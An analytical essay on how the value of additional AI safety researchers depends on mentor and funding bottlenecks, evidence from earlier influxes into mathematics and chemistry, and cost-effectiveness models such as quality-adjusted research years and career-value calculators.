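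In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that when the US government spends more on research, a significant part of the money goes into higher wages, because the number of scientists responds little to pay. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well such spending works may be 30 to 50% too high. The effect on junior wages is probably smaller in AI safety, because the field is tiny compared with the pool of software engineers and machine-learning researchers it can recruit from. The effect could be larger for people who already have several years' experience in AI safety, since higher pay mostly moves them from one safety organisation to another.

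Money can relieve a shortage of compute much faster, because a researcher with a grant can rent chips within days. But grantmakers first have to decide who gets the grant. If ten grantmakers can each assess $20 million of projects a year, a funder with $300 million can spend only $200 million that year. A further donation will add to the unspent balance, even if some researchers still lack funding. The manager at Coefficient Giving who said that money sits idle for lack of one more grantmaker was describing this situation.

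### Juniors who become mentors

All these figures cover a single year. A junior researcher who adds little now may become a mentor later, and in a field short of mentors, her mentoring could be most of the value she adds.

To put numbers on this, go back to the invented field and assume that an unsupervised junior produces 0.25 units a year. A funder hires one more. After L years she has a probability p of becoming a mentor, and from then on she supervises four juniors who would otherwise have no one, which adds 3 units a year. If she has no time left for research of her own, her expected contribution by year T, for T later than L, is:

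0.25T + 2.75p(T − L)

Suppose the funder could instead have spent the money on compute for juniors who already have mentors, adding 0.5 units a year. Hiring the junior is the better choice only if p is high enough:

| Years until she can mentor | Needed chance, 3-year deadline | 5-year deadline | 10-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | Impossible | 23% | 13% |
| 4 | Impossible | 45% | 15% |

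The deadline is the date after which further research no longer helps, perhaps because someone has built a dangerously capable AI system. If it is three years away, hiring juniors for their future as mentors makes sense only if training is very quick. If it is ten years away, the length of training matters much less than the chance that they become mentors at all. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* makes the related point that ordinary scientific research also trains the people who do it, and that this training is worth more in young researchers because they have longer careers ahead. A short deadline removes most of that advantage for young researchers in AI safety.

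The chance of becoming a mentor is an assumption in this example. MATS says 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and 10% co-founded a start-up in the area that is still active. Founders usually end up supervising people, so more than a tenth of fellows may well become mentors of some kind. But MATS chooses its fellows carefully and gives them mentors, whereas the extra junior has to learn largely on her own.

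The calculation also treats research in year nine as equal in value to research this year. If early work is worth more, the required chances go up. The calculation leaves out the juniors she trains who later become mentors themselves, and counting them would lower the figures in the ten-year column.

A bigger uncertainty is whether mentors will still be scarce when she becomes one. If 40 of the 600 juniors, or one in fifteen, became mentors and nobody else joined, the field would have 140 mentors with 560 places, enough for all 560 remaining juniors. That would end the shortage, and under fixed proportions another mentor would add nothing.

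In a growing field the shortage can last much longer, because mentors come from earlier, smaller groups of recruits. Suppose it takes four years to become a mentor, all recruits are beginners and nobody leaves. If the field grows by 40% a year, the rate implied by Stephen McAleese's two counts, only 26% of its members have at least four years' experience. With four juniors to each mentor, 20% of the field must be mentors, so more than three-quarters of the experienced people would have to mentor. At 21% a year, his fitted growth rate for technical staff, 43% of the experienced people would have to. Recruiting senior people from neighbouring fields would reduce both shares and may be the quickest way to end a mentor shortage, provided they need less than four years to learn the subject.

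### How to tell which input is scarce

Nobody can observe a production function directly, so people who argue about bottlenecks usually rely on four kinds of observation, each of which has several possible causes.

| Observation | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Posts stay empty despite high pay | Too few suitable people | Slow hiring, needlessly narrow requirements, or companies that pay even more |
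| Organisations reject applicants they consider good | Too little money or too few supervisors | Internal limits on headcount, or one opening with several strong candidates |
| Good projects go without funding | Too little money | Too few grantmakers, or disagreement about which projects are good |
| Funders or organisations don't spend their budgets | Too few people, projects or grantmakers | A decision to save for better opportunities, or money that arrived late in the year |

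An unfilled job is hard to interpret without knowing the salary. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a blog post about organisations in the effective altruism movement, includes a reviewer's comment that when people say there are no onions, they mean there are none at ten rupees a kilo. The reviewer also asked whether an employer that can't afford to raise salaries is really short of money rather than talent. Sometimes it is, but if the only candidates need years of training, a higher salary won't make them ready this year.

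Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, likewise define a shortage in terms of the wage, as a sustained period in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the going pay and conditions. The best sign is that vacancies become more numerous and last longer. Where vacancy data are missing, they look for employers who advertise more widely, raise pay, lower their requirements or start training people themselves. They found no shortage in four American occupations where shortages had been reported earlier, although a severe recession had probably ended any that existed. An AI safety organisation that complains of a shortage but has done none of these things may not be as short of staff as it thinks, though one with too few supervisors cannot easily offer training.

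High rejection rates are harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours says a typical application process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so an organisation that tripled its acceptance rate would still reject most people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many also take fewer people than they have room for. The number of places can't be the limit in programmes that leave places unfilled. Either most applicants fall short or the selectors are too strict, and we can't tell which from the acceptance rate.

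Even when rejected candidates are clearly good, outsiders may not be able to tell why they were rejected. The same blog post quotes Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, who said it had turned away many strong candidates whom it would have hired if it had more money or management capacity, or could have grown faster without overwhelming everyone. According to the MATS interviews, internal headcount rules stopped some large organisations from growing even though they had room to.

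Combinations of observations are more informative. If mentors are the main constraint, organisations should be turning away promising juniors and offering high pay for experienced researchers while still having money in reserve. If money is the main constraint, they should be turning away experienced people too, and their reserves should be low. A shortage of grantmakers would leave good projects waiting months for a decision while the funder's balance grows. The most direct test is to change one input and observe the result. If an organisation receives a large unconditional grant and has the same staff and output a year later, it was probably short of something other than money.

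Any such finding can go out of date quickly. 80,000 Hours describes jobs that drew so many good applicants that employers couldn't choose between the best, though the same jobs would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier. Training a mentor takes longer than that, so a student who plans her career around today's shortage may find it has ended before she is ready.

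## What other sciences show when their numbers grow

Nobody has varied the size of the AI safety field to measure the effect on its output. The closest substitutes are two episodes in which political upheaval abroad suddenly brought foreign experts into an American science. In mathematics, the newcomers seem mostly to have displaced people already in the field, but in chemistry, American research in the newcomers' subjects grew far faster than in comparable subjects.

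### Soviet mathematicians

For decades, Soviet mathematicians worked almost in isolation from the West and specialised in different fields. They published 1.4 papers for every American one in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, including 336 to the United States, where about 29,000 mathematicians had published in the previous two decades. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran) measures how closely each American's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of fields, and compares how output changed after 1992 for Americans with more and less overlap.

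An American whose work matched the Soviet mix perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, or about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published. But hardly anyone overlapped perfectly. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation with the Soviet mix was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 3%.

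The quarter of Americans with the most overlap also wrote about a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth. Those who wrote papers with an émigré had neither this kind of loss nor a gain. Overlap made mathematicians with less than ten years' experience much more likely to stop publishing, and had far less effect on more experienced ones.

The value of an additional researcher depends more on total output than on who produced it. Borjas and Doran estimated what the established Americans would have produced each year without the influx, and compared this with the actual combined output of the Americans and the émigrés.

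| Annual output | Predicted without émigrés | Established Americans | Émigrés in the US | Net difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1992–99 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | −236 (190) |
| Papers, 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 432 | +284 (167) |
| Citations, 1992–2008 | 38,194 | 36,668 | 2,945 | +1,418 (2,362) |

None of the net differences is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés did not greatly increase the total. For the 1990s this seems right, because even at the favourable end of the margin of error, only a little over a third of the émigrés' papers were additional. For the whole period, the best estimate is that about two-thirds were additional, but the data are compatible with anything from none to all. The predictions are also rough, since the Americans with the least overlap published 39% more in the 1990s than predicted.

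The most likely reason for the crowding is that the number of research posts barely changed. American departments that granted doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the highest-ranked departments shrank. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all refused. Limited journal space seems to have mattered too. Across the ten countries with the most mathematicians, a small sample, losses were larger where more émigrés arrived and where mathematicians published more in international journals.

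### German chemists

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university staff. By 1941, 93 of the 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria had lost their posts, and 26 of the 93 later worked in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, studied 166 categories of American patents in which the 535 chemists had been active. Sixty of the categories included a patent by at least one émigré, and the other 106 served as the comparison.

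Moser and colleagues counted patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own. In the émigré categories, the average rose from 149 a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards, compared with a rise from 218 to 249 in the others. After adjusting for the age of each category, foreign patenting and patent-sharing agreements between companies, they estimated the gain at 75 patents a year per category, or 31%.

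Émigrés might have chosen subjects that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues predicted where émigrés would work from the subjects in which the dismissed chemists had held American patents before 1933. This raised the estimated gain to 71%. But when the researchers let each subject follow its own earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant, and they accept that the main figure could be too high.

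The gain is also far too large for 26 people to have produced. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 categories makes 4,500 a year, or about 170 per émigré, though the true figure is somewhat lower because one patent can count in several categories. Moser and colleagues suggest that many less prominent refugees worked in the same subjects as the professors. They traced 34 junior chemists who moved to the United States and patented mostly in the same categories.

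The growth came from newcomers, not established American inventors. Established inventors who worked in the émigrés' subjects did no better after 1933 than other inventors, and by some estimates slightly worse. Each émigré category gained about 58 additional first-time inventors a year, a 35% increase, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 categories. Some had worked with the émigrés directly. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, though many were presumably young in 1933 and would have patented more anyway.

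### Why the results differ

Neither group of established researchers gained from the arrivals. The studies disagree about total output, partly because they counted different people. Borjas and Doran's totals leave out anyone who started publishing after 1989, and in chemistry new people produced the growth. Including new mathematicians would probably not have changed Borjas and Doran's result, however. Students of Soviet advisers published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but only 3% of students had such an adviser. Students of Americans in Soviet-style fields published less. By Borjas and Doran's rough calculation, the average student gained 0.007 papers a year from the Soviet advisers and lost 0.038 through the damage to American ones.

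A bigger difference is that invention has more room to grow than academic mathematics. A patent office can grant any number of patents, and a company can open another laboratory if the work pays. But a mathematics department with no vacancy can hire even a brilliant émigré only if somebody else leaves.

The newcomers also differed in how much they competed with the people already there. Soviet mathematicians brought new ideas, and one of them helped Persi Diaconis of Harvard with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. But the Americans who could make most use of Soviet ideas were also the ones competing with the émigrés for jobs. The chemists tended to enter subjects in which American invention was weak, partly because antisemitic employers kept them out of stronger ones, so they had fewer rivals and more to teach. With only two cases, we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from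 these differences and how much from the room for growth. Time may matter as well, since the gains in chemistry were largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, two decades or more after the chemists arrived.

### What senior researchers pass on

According to Moser and colleagues, Waldinger's earlier work on the same dismissals found that doctoral students in Germany did worse when their universities lost professors. Departments that lost professors produced less for many years, mainly because they hired weaker people afterwards. The colleagues who stayed behind were no less productive than before. Borjas and Doran cite Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), who found that a star scientist's co-authors became much less productive after the star died.

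If AI safety works the same way, a senior researcher mostly helps students and close collaborators and improves the quality of later hires, and does very little for others just by being in the same building. This supports valuing a potential mentor differently from someone who would only be a colleague. But these studies are about eminent scientists, and an ordinary mentor may add much less.

### Falling output per researcher

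Slower changes in the size of a field are harder to interpret, because other things change over the same period. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares growth in research effort with growth in results over several decades. It defines research productivity as the percentage improvement per year divided by the number of researchers.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth, about 35% a year, stayed steady for nearly half a century, but the number of researchers needed to sustain it rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to less than an eighteenth of its level in the early 1970s, a decline of 6.8% a year.

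These figures fit the logarithmic curve well if every doubling of chip density is equally valuable. At 6.8% a year, research effort doubles in about ten years, while density doubles five times, so each doubling of effort brought the same gain. If returns had followed a square root, an 18-fold rise in effort would have made density double about four times as fast, but the doublings did not speed up. However, two steady trends can't show what would have happened if chip companies had suddenly doubled their staff.

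Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to the paper, objects to treating constant percentage growth as normal. By its count, transistor density had doubled 25 times, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as many transistors as the first. With 18 times as many researchers, each would add nearly two million times as many transistors as before. Whether researchers became less productive therefore depends on whether we measure their output in doublings or in transistors added.

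This objection holds for chip research but not for AI safety research. A 35% improvement adds more transistors to a chip each year, whereas cutting risk by a fixed percentage removes less of it each time. Halving a 10% chance of catastrophe removes five percentage points, and halving it again removes only two and a half. So if each breakthrough in AI safety removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, each is worth less than the last, even if breakthroughs never become harder to find.

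Bloom and colleagues also tested whether new lines of research make up for the exhaustion of old ones, as new subfields might in AI safety. In the American economy as a whole, where new products appear all the time, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by a little less than half, so output per researcher has fallen 41-fold. New lines of research evidently did not prevent the decline, though it might have been steeper without them. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund used the same method and found a decline outside the United States as well.

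### Attention in large fields

The best work may also be harder to notice in a larger field. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared subjects of different sizes, and the same subject in different years, measuring size by the number of papers published.

| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
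|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work more than they build on it | 49% | 13% |

The disruption measure rates a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it drew on. Chu and Evans argue that people with too much to read fall back on famous papers, and that when new ideas arrive too quickly, they keep one another from gaining a following. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

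Large fields are usually old, and an old field could settle on a few classic papers because they are good. Chu and Evans still find an effect of size after allowing for time, but say they cannot rule out other causes. Infoproc's blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) calls their hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools that one small laboratory can check for itself, such as deep learning. In AI safety, a training method that visibly improves today's models will probably spread however crowded the field becomes, but a theory about controlling systems that don't exist yet can't be checked this way and could easily go unread.

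### How far the findings apply to AI safety

AI safety is probably still small by Chu and Evans's measure. If each of its roughly 600 technical researchers wrote two papers a year, the field would produce 1,200, near the low end of Chu and Evans's range. But many of these papers compete for readers with the rest of AI research, which is one of the ten largest subjects in the data. AI safety researchers may easily notice a new result while the engineers who could use it miss it.

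The Soviet influx was also small, adding only about 1% to the number of established American mathematicians, while by Stephen McAleese's two counts, AI safety is growing by about 40% a year. Crowding in AI safety isn't necessarily 40 times worse, because the mathematicians arrived without funding for new jobs, whereas most people who join AI safety do so because somebody has created a post for them.

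The relevant comparison therefore depends on who is asking. A software engineer who applies for an existing post is in a similar position to an émigré mathematician, because if she gets it, somebody else does not. A funder who pays for a new post and a supervisor is closer to the chemistry case. AI safety has clearly had room to expand over several years, but the number of places with good mentors may be nearly fixed in any one year. In mathematics, the losses were no smaller a decade later, because people who stop publishing rarely return to academic research. Someone who misses out on an AI safety job can work as an engineer for a year and apply again, so displacement probably does less lasting harm than it did in mathematics.

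The subject matter of AI safety also changes much faster than that of mathematics or chip design. A theorem stays proved, and chip designers spent decades improving the same measure. New AI systems keep raising new questions for safety researchers, so the easy work is less likely to run out as quickly as Bloom and colleagues found it did for chips. But findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next, so the field accumulates less knowledge.

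The weakest part of the comparison with other sciences is how it measures output. Papers, patents and citations are reasonable signs of progress in mathematics or chemistry, but AI safety research aims to reduce the chance of a disaster. One safeguard that every leading company adopts could reduce that chance more than a thousand well-cited papers. If a stronger researcher displaces a weaker one, the number of papers may stay the same while the risk falls. And a popular method that mainly helps companies build dangerous systems sooner will still count as a success if progress is measured by citations.

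## Models that count quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety compared programmes that draw people into the field, including its own, by counting years of research and weighting each year by its likely usefulness. This measure falls between counting papers and estimating the risk itself. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes the models for students, and the center built similar ones for events aimed at working researchers.

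A quality-adjusted research year (QARY) is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Six weights convert any other year of research into QARYs.

| Weight | Standard case (weight 1) | Other values |
|---|---|---|
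| Role | Research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average machine-learning researcher | About 1.5 for PhD students in a top university's safety group |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | 10 for trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off), 0 for unrelated topics |
| Career stage | Peak productivity | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Date | Now | 0.8 next year, 0.17 in eight years |
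| Staying in the field | Certain to be in AI research | The probability that she still is |

The weights multiply, so a professor of average ability who spends this year on trojans produces about 100 QARYs, while a student halfway through a PhD on adversarial robustness produces 0.05.

### From participants to QARYs

The center starts with a hypothetical programme that costs $200,000 and takes ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would work for 58 years, from graduation in two years' time until retirement. The programme moves the students into adversarial robustness from topics with no relevance to AI safety, and all the other weights are 1. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the ten of them add 11.6, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

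The calculation for the real programmes follows the same steps with more realistic weights. The center's undergraduate stipend programme costs $50,000 and pays about 24 students to do safety research.

| Weights included so far | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| As in the invented programme | 28 | 560 |
| Career paths and roles | 130 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 900 | 18,000 |
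| Career stage, leaving AI research and date | 17 | 340 |

The last step removes 98% of the value, mostly because it weights work by date. In the invented programme, that weight alone would make 58 years of work equivalent to 2.9 years done now, reducing the result from 58 to 2.9 QARYs per million dollars.

Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the models use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The average of the results is the expected benefit.

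The final figures differ enormously between programmes:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme and scholarship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Baseline: fund a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: fund a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
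| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Readers were puzzled that a single scientist could produce 84 QARYs in a year. The center assumed that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and moves to trojans, a topic with ten times the standard relevance. Multiplying the two gives 100, and small reductions for date and productivity bring it down to 84. One reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and found every ability setting equal to one. The tenfold ability matters because participants in the student programmes are of roughly average ability. If a funder could find only an average scientist, the baseline would fall to 17 QARYs per million dollars, and the student group would go from slightly worse than funding a scientist to about eight times better.

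The figure for the social event drew more doubt. A reader who worked through that part of the code found that the benefit came from raising the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257, or 25%, which they found surprising for a party. The absolute change is small, but it applies to everything the attendees do afterwards. The center's other weights imply that the rest of a career is worth a little over four years of work done now, and that the average attendee counts as about 2.2 scientists, because professors count as ten. Multiplying these by the increase of 0.05 gives roughly half a QARY for each of some 300 guests, at about $15 per guest.

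The center asked people who run such programmes what they believed about participants' research topics, then adjusted the answers for consistency. Nobody tracked participants to see whether their research changed. The center calls this "not a robust method" and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. It also says that a programme's result could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics are relevant. For Atlas, it had to guess without the organisers, who were too busy to help, and it left out the programme's aims beyond technical safety research. The center's own events ranked highest, which invites suspicion, though it estimated that its own summer course produced only 19 QARYs per million dollars.

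The student models also compare each participant's career with and without the student programme, including the chance of getting into a leading PhD programme and then a job at a leading institution, but they leave out the applicant whom the participant displaces. The field loses nothing if that applicant would have studied something unrelated to safety. But if he would have worked on safety too, much of the gain disappears, as seems to have happened when Soviet mathematicians competed for a fixed number of American jobs.

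### Where the size of the field comes in

The QARY formula doesn't depend on how many researchers there already are. If a funder doubled the field, every researcher-year would keep its weight and the total would double. The models for professional events allow for diminishing returns within a programme, since each extra dollar spent on a workshop attracts fewer people, but not for diminishing returns to the field as a whole.

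The field's growth affects the estimates only through the research discount rate, the percentage by which a year of research is worth less if done next year instead of now. The center uses 20% and considers 30% plausible. It argues that new subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially, so early work faces less competition and has more influence on the subfield's direction. The center thinks mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. It says dangerous AI arriving sooner would be another reason to use a higher rate.

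Stephen McAleese's counts provide a check. If returns are logarithmic and the field grows by 21% in a year, an additional researcher is worth 1/1.21 as much at the end of the year as at the start, a fall of 17%.

| Annual growth of the field | Fall in marginal value, logarithmic returns | Fall, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (his fitted rate for technical staff) | 17% | 9% |
| 24% (his fitted rate for technical organisations) | 19% | 10% |
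| 40% (implied by his two counts of the whole field) | 29% | 15% |

So 20% is about right for crowding if returns are logarithmic and McAleese's fitted rates are correct, but about double what it should be if returns follow a square root. The 40% growth rate would justify the center's higher figure of 30%.

A discount for date is still a crude substitute for a discount for headcount. It is the same whether the field triples or stops hiring, and whether a programme adds ten researchers or ten thousand. A constant 20% discount matches logarithmic returns only if the field grows by 25% a year for as long as the model runs, which would turn 1,100 people into about 95,000 within twenty years. This assumption has little effect on the results, because work done more than twenty years from now gets only about 1% of the total weight. Double counting is a more practical danger, since anyone who divides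 by the size of a growing field and then applies the full 20% counts the same crowding twice.

### How the discount rate reorders programmes

A student halfway through a four-year degree will take roughly eight years to finish a PhD. At an annual discount rate of 20%, one research year now is worth 1/0.8⁸, or about six, research years eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, one research year now is worth 1/1.2⁸, or about 0.23, research years eight years from now. The value of the student's future research relative to research done now therefore differs about 26-fold between the two assumptions.

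The discount rate changes the ranking of programmes because some produce research immediately and others much later. Suppose that a million dollars buys either 10 research years now, by redirecting professionals, or 30 research years eight years from now, by training students. If research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, the students' work is worth only 5 present-day years, half as much as the professionals'. With no discount, it is worth three times as much. The two options are equal at a rate of about 13%, which is well within the range of reasonable opinion.

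A high discount rate greatly reduces the estimated value of anyone at the start of a career. At 20%, a career that began today and never ended would be worth only five years of present-day work, and the same career starting in eight years would be worth 0.84 years. A funder who accepts this rate should therefore prefer one year of work from a scientist today to the entire career of an equally able student who is halfway through university.

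The center found the same pattern in its results, where higher rates favour professional events over student programmes. Among the student programmes, higher rates favour the university group because some of its members are already doing PhDs. That group ranks first of the four at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

### Reasons for preferring early or late work

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gave one main reason for waiting, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see which problems matter. Someone who works on the wrong problem, or on one that other people would have solved anyway, wastes effort she could have directed better later.

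But Ord also gave four reasons for acting early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens. Training and better organisation bring benefits in every year that follows. Recruiting can make the field grow, and he thought an hour of early recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. Finally, some research has to proceed in stages, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. He was least sure of this reason, because business examples suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

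Ord guessed that direct research in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. Over that period, a tenfold rise in the value of direct research is equivalent to a discount rate of about minus 7 to minus 10%. His argument therefore implies a negative discount rate for direct research but a strong preference for early recruiting. The QARY models partly allow for this by counting the research that participants in a programme today do later, but they don't count the people those participants go on to recruit or train.

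By 2026 Ord's view of direct work had changed. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research non-profit Forethought, he gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years and a median date of 2038. (He defines transformative AI roughly as systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that double the rate of scientific progress.) A project that takes five years to produce results therefore keeps about 80% of its value, a loss of only 4 to 5% a year. He adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

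The two effects together give a rough test of the center's figure. With 21% growth and logarithmic returns, crowding lowers the value of research by 17% a year and Ord's deadline lowers what is left by another 4 to 5%, for a total of about 21%. With square-root returns, the total is about 13%, the rate at which the two programmes in the example above were equal. Still, Ord thinks people in the field underrate projects that need five or more years, including training students, because the best of them can be several times better than the alternatives.

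Better AI systems, however, raise the value of later research, because some safety research becomes possible only once there are suitable models to study. The center acknowledges this view but argues that studies of deception or power-seeking in current language models will carry over to a significant extent. To cancel a 20% discount rate, better models alone would have to make a year of research 25% more useful every year. To turn the rate into minus 20%, they would have to make it 50% more useful every year. Paul Christiano's experience with methods that failed on GPT-3 and worked on later models suggests that gains like this happen for particular topics. They seem less likely for topics such as the design of dangerous-capability tests, where early results shape what companies do next.

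### A student's calculator

The QARY models don't estimate how much a QARY reduces the risk. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship, went further in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026). The paper expresses the value of a career as the size of the donation that would do the same good if given to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500.

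The imagined researcher graduates in May 2029 and works until 2033, when, the calculator assumes, human-level AI will make her work irrelevant. She is 30% as productive as the average researcher for two years and 70% for the remaining 1.6, so she produces 1.7 quality-adjusted years. This adjusts only for productivity, not for the center's other weights. The whole field produces about 15,000 such years. In the calculator, each doubling of that total reduces the risk of catastrophe by 5% of its current level, the low end of the 5 to 10% that Hazem found in a comment under Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022). Another reader replied that it was extraordinarily hard to pin down how a field's output depends on its talent, and suspected that nobody could write a concrete formula.

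The stated inputs can be multiplied through as follows:

1. An extra 1.7 years on top of 15,000 is 0.00016 of a doubling, which cuts the risk by 0.0008% of its level.
2. The risk is 0.75%, so the absolute cut is about 6 in 100 million.
3. Hazem assumes that only 30% of her contribution is additional, because someone else might have done the job, which leaves 1.8 in 100 million.
4. With 90 billion people at stake, counting future generations, this saves about 1,650 lives in expectation.
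5. At $4,000 a life, her career is worth $6.6 million.

The published total is $13.6 million, about twice as much. This gap would arise if the calculator gave her an equal share of the benefit from about three doublings, which would be an average value rather than a marginal one. Another published figure is hard to reproduce. Lowering the benefit per doubling from 5% to 3% should cut the result by two-fifths, from $5.1 million a year to about $3 million, but Hazem reports $1 million.

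These discrepancies are small beside the uncertainty in the inputs. Changing one at a time gives:

| Change | Value of the career |
|---|---|
| None | $6.6 million |
| Risk of catastrophe 25% | $220 million |
| Risk of catastrophe 0.38% | $3.4 million |
| 10% reduction per doubling | $13 million |
| Only 10% of her contribution is additional | $2.2 million |
| Field produces 30,000 quality-adjusted years | $3.3 million |
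| Only the 8 billion people alive now count | $0.6 million |

The table includes a 25% risk because Hazem had wrongly attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record. One of its members pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem couldn't say where 0.75% had come from, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The 0.38% comes from superforecasters, people with strong records on real-world questions, in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Specialists in the same tournament estimated 3%.

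Hazem concludes that the value of an AI safety career has a very high floor, because someone would need to hold several sceptical beliefs at once to reject it. That is true, but the effects of those beliefs multiply. Each of the four sceptical changes in the table (the lower risk, the smaller contribution, the larger field and counting only people now alive) is a fairly ordinary opinion, and together they reduce the value to about $50,000 over the whole career, which many software engineers could donate.

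The 15,000 depends on how fast the field grows. If the field grew by 40% a year from 2025 to 2033, instead of the 21% Hazem cites, it would produce about twice as much research in that time and the career would be worth half as much. The student therefore has to forecast how many people will join the field before the deadline, including those who join after her.

The productivity figure is less reliable than its source suggests. It comes from a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, in which the less productive half of the tenured staff wrote 15% of the publications. New graduates might be more or less productive than those staff.

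Michael Dickens, commenting on the calculator, thought its biggest omission was the chance that safety research does harm. Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling reduces the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which would leave 80% of the benefit. Schmied's 60 to 40 odds that research helps rather than harms would leave 20%, or $1.3 million, if the possible harm were as large as the possible benefit.

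The comparison with GiveWell also sets safety research against donations to global health, whereas most people in the field face a choice between doing safety research and funding it. McAleese at first read the result as a reason to do safety research instead of donating to the field, until another reader pointed out that the donations went to global health. Someone already convinced that AI safety matters needs to compare her own research with what her salary would pay for if she donated it to an AI safety group. The probability of catastrophe and the number of people at stake multiply the value of both options, so they cancel out. The comparison then depends on her ability relative to whoever the money would fund, and on how replaceable each of them is.

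### Other estimates of the same kind

An earlier model, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, used the same logarithmic curve and gave a much larger estimate. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The model assumes that a field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and estimates that one more career in a field of 350 averts 49 microdooms. In a field of 1,100, the same formula gives about 16.

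Hazem's inputs to the calculator give 0.06 microdooms before the adjustment for replaceability, about 1/800 of the microdooms model's 49. A factor of 32 comes from the benefit of doubling research effort, which is 1.2 percentage points in the microdooms model and less than 0.04 in the calculator. The remaining factor of 25 comes from how the two measure effort. The microdooms model adds one person to a headcount of 350, while the calculator adds 1.7 research years to a total of 15,000 that includes future growth. The calculator handles this step better because its method is much closer to describing a four-year career in a growing field.

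The microdooms estimate also depends heavily on the choice of curve. If risk falls in a straight line by 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, one more career averts 10 microdooms. A third version divides a 10-point reduction among the 350 people already at work, some of whom contribute far more than others, and gives a mean of 286 microdooms per person. Because this is an average rather than a marginal value, a newcomer who used it would overstate her own contribution about sixfold if the logarithmic version is right.

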